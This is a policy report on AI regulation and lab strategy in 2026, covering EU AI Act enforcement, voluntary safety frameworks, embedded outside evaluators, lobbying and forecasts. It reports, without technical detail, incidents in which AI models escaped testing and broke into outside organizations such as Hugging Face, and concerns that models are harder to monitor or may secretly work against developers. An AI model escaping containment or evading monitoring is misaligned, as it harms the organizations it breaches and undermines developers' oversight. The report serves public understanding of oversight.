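Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it got the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's approach before then as very cooperative.

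Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and can be fined if it still does not answer.

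The first serious test of the AI Act was the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI notified the EU of it under the Act, Euractiv reported. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, still complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post.

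OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

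By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it had not announced any fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

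Any case may depend on whether the Act applies to what labs do before they release a model. The Act exempts research and testing, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the incidents fall outside the law. The other view is that the escapes revealed a breach of the separate duty to assess and reduce risks. The Code supports this view, because its signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's development, but signing a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to what the Act exempts. If those lawyers are right, European law has much the same gap that OpenAI asked California to close in August, and a lab could cause serious damage with an unreleased model without breaking the EU's main AI law.

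OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have cooperated so far, at least in handing over documents and answering questions. Neither has publicly tested the research exemption in court, and neither has much reason to until the Commission opens a case. Their response to a formal investigation would reveal more than their signatures did, because they would have to choose between accepting a costly order and fighting it.

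### Political pressure and a small staff

The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react to a fine. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price." *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and advocacy groups urged the Commission to use its powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape enforcement for years.

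Trump's threats could protect labs that didn't ask for his help. If the Commission settles for modest changes, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the labs persuaded it, the evidence was weak, or it wanted to avoid a trade dispute. Only the first would result from the labs' own nonmarket strategy.

The AI Office's small staff is another reason for it to be cautious. It had 145 employees in July, but only 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. These employees have to supervise companies that know far more than they do about the companies' models. In November, several advocacy groups and researchers told EU leaders that the strictest duties still relied on developers' own declarations, and asked for the means to check claims about computing power and test results.

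The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office adequate resources but does not set a number. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people. Pour Demain, an advocacy group that favors strict enforcement, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

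## Voluntary safety frameworks and outside evaluators

European regulators and American officials rely heavily on what developers tell them about their own models. To make their statements more credible, labs have published frameworks for managing severe risks and let outside evaluators check some of their work. Both practices began voluntarily. A firm may regulate itself so that critics see less need for a law, as in the model of Maxwell and colleagues. But a voluntary practice can also make a law easier to pass, because it shows legislators that companies can comply.

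### The chemical industry's program

During the 1980s the share of people with a favorable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The worst accident of that period, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for the failures of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created a program called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

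Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel members that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so.

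In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Their data came from the toxic-release reports that US factories must file, and covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were in the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

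Members were dirtier than their competitors when the program began, and they improved more slowly afterward. They cut emissions no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began cutting them faster. One possible reason is that the program drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study better supports a more modest conclusion, that the program did not make members improve faster than other firms. Emissions across the industry still fell by nearly half.

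King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's program, which was backed by a regulator and had a better reputation for reducing risk. Twice, the industry's own inspectors gave their assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders," people who know enough to judge a company and do not answer to it.

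By 2002 the chemical industry had added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to an industry statement in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the study with helping to improve Responsible Care.

Like nuclear operators, frontier labs are few and easy for outsiders to tell apart. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, whereas a lab that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

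### From pledges to frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary pledges at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights, report publicly on what their models could do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The pledges carried no penalties and left most of the details to the companies.

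Sixteen companies, now including xAI, made more specific commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say which risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds the company had set.

A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and specifies the safeguards the company will have before a model reaches them. Enough labs had frameworks by December 2025 that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, updated a comparison of the elements the frameworks share.

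Like Responsible Care, these frameworks let companies set their own targets. Some differ by including a promise to stop, which could cost a lab far more than a management practice would cost a chemical company.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its safeguards. The promise did not depend on what other labs did.

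In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment. The new version replaced the safety levels with a requirement for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety," as Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic now planned at least to match any strong safety measures its competitors had, but if it could not do so despite considerable effort, it would not delay its models for that reason.

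Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made its original promise in 2023, and that promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company.

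Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, made much the same objection. To an outsider, the safety levels mainly served to constrain Anthropic, or at least to make it admit that it had broken a promise. A company that only has to make a strong argument for safety can usually find one. Mowshowitz also asked who would decide whether an argument was strong, and assumed that Anthropic would judge its own. Even readers who trust Anthropic to do that may not trust Meta or xAI. Mowshowitz conceded that letting the government decide is also risky, because officials could use a veto over new models as leverage for other purposes.

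The model of self-regulation predicts that promises weaken when the threat of legislation recedes, but it is unclear whether the threat had receded in this case. Although President Trump's order against state AI laws had reduced it two months earlier, SB 53 had taken effect in January and New York's governor had just signed the RAISE Act.

SB 53 did not prevent the change. The law requires a lab to publish any important revision to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons, but the revised framework need not be as strict as the old one.

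Anthropic's later conduct is some evidence that it meant what it said about competition. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier," an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. He wanted each lab to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that labs could check one another's promises, and he committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever the others did. But a joint slowdown would also help Anthropic if rivals were catching up, so its motive remains uncertain.

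### Why evaluators moved inside

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use AI agents. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wants to do embedded evaluation itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the break-in is a good example of what testing just before release can miss.

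Labs had already begun to give evaluators more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. After the summer's escapes, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

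On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees work at the company and that Anthropic cannot veto their publications. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

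A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is judging how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

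### Who chooses, who pays and what they can publish

The labs chose all of these evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who work on its premises and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. The revised FRONTIER Act would instead have the government assign evaluators.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but used free computing credits, mostly to analyze data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. These arrangements avoid auditors' usual problem of depending on clients' fees, but an evaluator can still depend on a lab for access, which no other source can supply.

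Goodfire has a closer relationship with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than an audit, although it will publish some of what it learns.

The other main arrangements compare as follows:

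| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, records and pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information; claims based only on employee conversations | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
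| Reports by early December | Two in November | None yet; two planned | None yet; one planned |

Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Under the rule on conversations, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of an accurate but embarrassing account.

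Transluce's restriction on internal-only models removes much of what an embedded evaluator might add for the public, because the summer's incidents happened during internal testing. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also report which access requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is not "employee-like."

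Altman's September promise was much broader than the November program. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By December 4, Nightingale researchers were warning that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

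A lab can also affect when the public learns of a problem. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix the problems they find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly allow this, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding that a company misjudged a risk or broke its own policy.

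### METR's findings and Anthropic's account

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can test it. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2," according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

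The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but judged the evidence for it inadequate.

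METR also made its own estimate, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spending 11 weeks interviewing roughly 15 employees and analyzing internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

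Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a good reason to redact details of a training method, but it creates a problem for the public, because the evidence that a lab is accelerating will often be the evidence its rivals most want. METR was still free to share its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

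Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research center that hosts lab staff. The rules that govern accountants would probably disqualify some of METR's staff. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

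METR's November reports count against part of this criticism. About two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, they contradicted the impression the company had given the public on a sensitive subject. METR staff have also found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Though it can tell the public that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, it cannot make the company do anything about it.

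### Two views of private oversight

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use protective technologies to influence the law. Encryption or synthetic data, for example, can help a company argue that an existing privacy law does not cover what it does with people's information. Companies can also use safety tests and alignment techniques, which are meant to make models behave as intended, to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Even a test that finds real dangers can persuade legislators to leave testing to companies.

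Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that legislators deliberately use private expertise. The government would authorize and oversee several private bodies, and a lab could choose to have one of them certify that the lab met a heightened standard of care. In return, the lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified lab's model to steal someone's savings, the victim could sue the criminal but generally not the lab.

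Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing certifiers could try different standards and methods. A certifier could examine the whole company, which makes sense when models change almost weekly and some of the risk comes from internal use. It could also pass safety information between labs that might break competition law by sharing it directly.

Labs might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but they work only if officials notice when a certifier has become too lenient, and officials may lack the expertise that made private certifiers attractive. But the plan has the outside authority that King and Lenox found missing from Responsible Care. It would also require more of labs than SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill, which required no outside certification.

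OpenAI's 2025 requests fit Yew and Judge's argument, since the company offered voluntary commitments in place of state rules. OpenAI and Anthropic's later support for mandatory audits in Illinois is harder to reconcile with a theory that companies use safety work mainly to avoid oversight.

### Which practices became law

Lawmakers have since turned several of the promises from 2023 and 2024 into duties:

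| Voluntary practice | Later law |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required by California, New York and Illinois |
| Protect model weights | Required by the EU for models with systemic risk; California requires labs to explain how they do it |
| Use outside evaluators | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 |
| Mark AI-generated content | Required in some cases by the EU and California |
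| Hold back a model whose risks the company cannot control | Not in the three states' laws |

Voluntary frameworks probably made these laws easier to pass. Legislators could answer the claim that safety plans were impractical by pointing to the plans labs had already published, and labs had less to lose from a duty they were already meeting. It is harder to establish whether the frameworks also delayed the laws. SB 53 came more than two years after the White House pledges, but nobody can observe how quickly states would have acted if the labs had promised nothing. Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 concerned the bill's design and the evidence for it.

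The effect on the content of state laws is clearer. States mostly adopted the parts of the frameworks on planning and disclosure. The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's original policy also included a promise to hold back a dangerous model. SB 1047 and New York's first bill would have made a similar promise binding, but neither provision survived.

State laws still depend on the voluntary documents they grew out of. If Anthropic had left its promise to pause in its policy, an Illinois auditor in 2028 could have reported a failure to honor it. Under the revised policy, the auditor would have to judge whether Anthropic had made a strong enough argument, possibly without a fixed standard.

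## What the cases predict for binding safety rules

No lab has yet operated under the government-assigned evaluators and correction orders that members of Congress now propose, so a forecast has to start from how labs and other firms responded to milder rules.

| Case | Opposition | First response | Later response | Venue | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco and ride-hailing | Cities restricting smoking or regulating drivers | Fight or ignore local rules | Ask states to override cities; app companies also went to voters | State legislatures, a California ballot | Overrides in about half the states for smoke-free rules and about 40 for ride-hailing |
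| Data centers | Residents and councils | Secrecy, requests for tax breaks | Larger payments, design changes, lawsuits, withdrawals | Towns, counties, courts | Some projects built, others canceled; moratoria spreading |
| State safety laws | Legislators in California, New York and Illinois | OpenAI and trade groups opposed SB 1047 | Labs accepted disclosure laws; OpenAI then asked for more | Legislatures and governors | Three disclosure laws, one with audits |
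| Override of state AI laws | State officials, safety groups, some conservatives | Seek an override with no federal rules | Sponsors offered federal duties in exchange | Congress, White House | No override |
| 2026 elections | Candidates who favored regulation | AI investors funded attacks on Alex Bores | Money moved to safer seats; Anthropic funded the other side | Primaries and general elections | Bores lost to another supporter of regulation; Democrats won Congress |
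| EU AI Act | EU legislators | Lobby against strict duties on models | Most labs signed the Code; Meta refused; other firms sought delay | EU institutions | Duties on models kept, other rules delayed |
| Voluntary frameworks | Critics and legislators | Pledges and published frameworks | More outside access; Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Summits and the labs themselves | Disclosure became law, the promise to stop did not |

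The seven rows are not independent tests, because the last five mostly involve the same few companies over the same three or four years. One change of mind at OpenAI can affect several rows.

### Four claims about timing

If firms respond mainly to a law's chances of passing, we should expect them to oppose a rule while it looks unlikely to pass, negotiate to move it toward disclosure requirements once passage looks likely, and seek a uniform law to override the others after several jurisdictions have acted. Once a law is in force, we should expect them to contest its definitions, deadlines and enforcement.

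Labs have sometimes supported binding rules that looked unlikely to pass. Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory disclosure in 2025, while Republican leaders were trying to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9, 2026. Six days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. By contrast, OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024, when the bill was close to reaching the governor. A company risks very little by supporting a bill that will not pass, so low odds are a poor guide to its position. The rule's content is a better guide, since companies fought hardest over liability and bans on dangerous releases.

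The cases fit the claim about disclosure better. California and New York ended up with weaker bills that relied more on disclosure. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright while Anthropic bargained over it, and both labs accepted audits in Illinois. OpenAI also asked California to require monitoring during training. It is also unclear how much the labs contributed to the softening in California.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic suggests that when a law looks likely, labs seem willing to accept outside checks as well as disclosure, but try to limit officials' power to stop a model. Politico published the draft in October 2026, after company representatives had quietly shown it to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and periodic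 outside evaluations. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

Anthropic's draft also supports the claim about overrides. The company opposed the 2025 moratorium, but after three states had passed safety laws, it proposed preempting state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. This was awkward because its head of state and local government relations had said the company hoped states would keep passing stronger laws. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then called the preemption language "not precise enough"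 and promised to revise it.

There are several misses here too:

- OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption in March 2025, before any state had a frontier safety law.
- When the fight over preemption resumed late that year, the major developers said little in public, as Leicht, in *The Night Before Preemption*, observed. They may have been content to let trade groups and super PACs argue for them.
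- OpenAI has since promoted matching state laws as a route to a national standard.
- At least 100 localities have paused data center development, by an estimate in The Conference Board's *Rising AI Opposition*, yet developers have mostly kept bargaining with towns.

The data center case suggests that an override is attractive only if the higher government is friendlier, a condition the claim leaves out. Texas had overridden its cities for Uber and Lyft, but in 2026 it imposed its own moratorium on data center approvals. A Congress under Democratic control will be less attractive to labs seeking an override than the last one was.

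The claim about how companies behave after a law passes is the hardest to judge, because enforcement has barely begun. Companies won a delay to parts of the EU's AI Act, Meta rejected the Code of Practice, and xAI sued over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI. But most of the labs signed the Code, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU and asked California to widen a law already in force. None of these laws has yet placed a heavy burden on a lab.

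### How Anthropic and OpenAI respond to legal power

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against AI labs that treat consumers unfairly or deceptively, without any new safety law. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands of more than 50 pages each for documents. According to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026), the agency wanted records of safety incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. It also planned to make top executives testify and to question outside AI organizations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the investigation to the summer.

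OpenAI's promise to "engage constructively" is weak evidence of its attitude to regulation, since the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands and few companies would announce plans to resist. Stronger evidence will be whether either lab disputes the FTC's authority over what happens during internal testing, or accepts a settlement that changes how it tests.

The request for marketing materials points to a legal risk in voluntary promises. If a lab tells customers that it tests every model in a certain way and then does not, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. This risk makes voluntary promises more credible, but it has the unwelcome side effect of giving lawyers a reason to advise labs to promise less.

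Anthropic discussed this problem in its S-1, the document a company must file with US securities regulators before it first sells shares to the public. It wrote that regulators had used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). A lab in that position has a selfish reason to want the same disclosure rules for everyone. Anthropic also told investors that the regulations it advocates could raise its costs and slow its growth.

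*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The length shows little about how likely Anthropic thinks any of the risks are, because companies list them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if the share price falls. The specific disputes named in the section are more useful. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic warned that officials might apply rules to it selectively or treat it worse in government contracts because of its views on safety.

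It had grounds for this fear. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That summer, after a hurried series of phone calls with Anthropic's executives, the government also imposed export controls that shut down two of the company's most advanced models.

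This history helps explain the most contested part of Anthropic's draft bill, which would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. The judge would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the judge would not also be required to consider the harm from leaving the model available. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, which might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

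Hashim considers the draft bill better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Requiring a judge is also a reasonable protection against officials who punish a company for its opinions. But the draft mainly protects the developer, and it could keep that protection while also telling the judge to weigh the danger on both sides.

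### Where the analogies fail

A data center's noise and water use mostly affect people who live nearby, so their local government can weigh those harms against a payment. But nobody can accept payment for a catastrophic risk on everyone's behalf. Suppose, hypothetically, that releasing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm spread evenly across the United States. The expected harm is $1 billion, of which a state with 2% of the population bears $20 million. If its officials considered only their own residents, they would accept any payment above $20 million, leaving other states to bear the remaining $980 million.

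Compensation after a disaster might not work either. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lab would go bankrupt long before it finished paying for such a disaster, and no payment could compensate the people who died.

Delay also matters more for AI than it did for smoking. Legislatures that repealed smoke-free preemption took 11 years on average. The delay harmed people, but cities could then pass the rules they had wanted. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates the influence of AI companies on politics as reversible but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even if a government ordered a lab to delete such a model, it could not easily prove to other countries that no copies remained. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and Barnett works at the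 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how governments could halt AI development. Still, a safety law delayed by ten years may come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

Unlike tobacco companies facing smoking bans, some labs also say they want regulation. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) argued that the company's call for regulation was good marketing because it was sincere. After reading the company's S-1, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

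That condition makes the offer hard to test, because Anthropic gives up nothing until others agree. Its response to a strong bill with a real chance of passing would be a better test, particularly if the bill gave officials powers that Anthropic's own draft left out.

### Five kinds of rule

The table gives the most likely response of each lab if a federal bill containing the rule looked likely to pass.

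| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Support, with one federal rule | Support, including incidents in testing | Accept, and ask for preemption | Accept, with narrow definitions | Comply, with little public support |
| Government-assigned audits | Support audits, seek a choice of auditor | Support audits, seek limits on access and publication | Object through trade groups | Oppose | Oppose |
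| Correction orders | Accept if a judge reviews them | Accept for clear breaches of a lab's own framework | Seek narrow grounds and appeals | Oppose | Oppose, and sue if ordered |
| Liability | Oppose a broad shield, seek limits on new liability | Seek protection for labs that meet a standard | Oppose through trade groups | Oppose | Oppose |
| Approval before release | Oppose unless it binds all labs and limits officials' discretion | Accept testing, oppose a veto | Oppose | Oppose strongly | Oppose, with less certainty |

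The entries for Google, Meta and xAI are less certain than the others. Google's and Meta's are based largely on what they did in 2025. That year Google asked for federal preemption and signed the EU's Code while criticizing it, and Meta refused to sign. The most recent evidence for xAI is its April 2026 lawsuit over Colorado's discrimination law. Any of the three may have changed its position since the summer's escapes.

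Labs already report some incidents, so they will probably argue about the details of a reporting duty, most importantly whether it covers unreleased models, as OpenAI proposed in California. Given the FTC's investigation, labs will probably also ask for confidentiality and for limits on how other agencies use their reports, because a report to a safety office could become evidence in a consumer protection case. Some protection would encourage prompt reporting, but complete protection would let a lab avoid responsibility for its own misconduct by reporting it.

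The labs' main concern about audits will be who chooses the auditor. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let labs pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits." OpenAI's pilot gives the company a say over which Transluce staff work on its premises and what assessors publish. Both labs could accept a compromise in which each lab chooses its own auditor from those the government has licensed. This would screen out incompetent auditors but leave the licensed ones competing for the labs' business.

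A correction order that suspends a model can cost a lab far more than fines would. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about eight minutes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed fines of $1 million a day and provisional suspensions of 45 days. One continuing violation would cost at most $45 million in ordinary fines over 45 days. A suspension of the same length, covering models that brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, would cost the company about $4.1 billion, or 91 times as much, assuming no customers switched to its other models. An order to fix a security flaw without withdrawing the model would cost much less, so labs have good reason to accept such orders while resisting suspensions.

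Liability divides Anthropic and OpenAI more clearly than any other rule, as their dispute over the Illinois liability shield showed. But a company can oppose a shield without supporting new liability, and Anthropic's warning about insurance shows how expensive new liability could be. OpenAI will probably offer to accept audits in return for protection from lawsuits, which is close to Dean Ball's proposal for private governance.

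Requiring approval before release would reverse the usual burden by making a lab wait for permission. Under Anthropic's draft, a lab could release a model unless the government convinced a judge to stop it. OpenAI favored licensing in 2023, but the 2026 blueprint attributed to it gave the government no veto. Meta might object most, because it asked the EU to exempt open-source models, and a developer cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded. Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 is some evidence that xAI would be less opposed, though it dates from 2024.

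### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The probabilities below are this report's own judgments, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. A lab counts as endorsing a bill only if the company publicly supports that bill by name. Support from an employee or trade group does not count. "The five labs" are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, including any successor companies.

| Forecast | Probability | Resolution date | Evidence |
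|---|---:|---|---|
| Congress enacts a law that stops states from enforcing stricter catastrophic-risk rules on frontier developers | 15% | December 31, 2028 | Text of the enacted law |
| At least three of the five labs endorse the same federal bill requiring incident reports | 40% | December 31, 2027 | Company statements and the bill's text |
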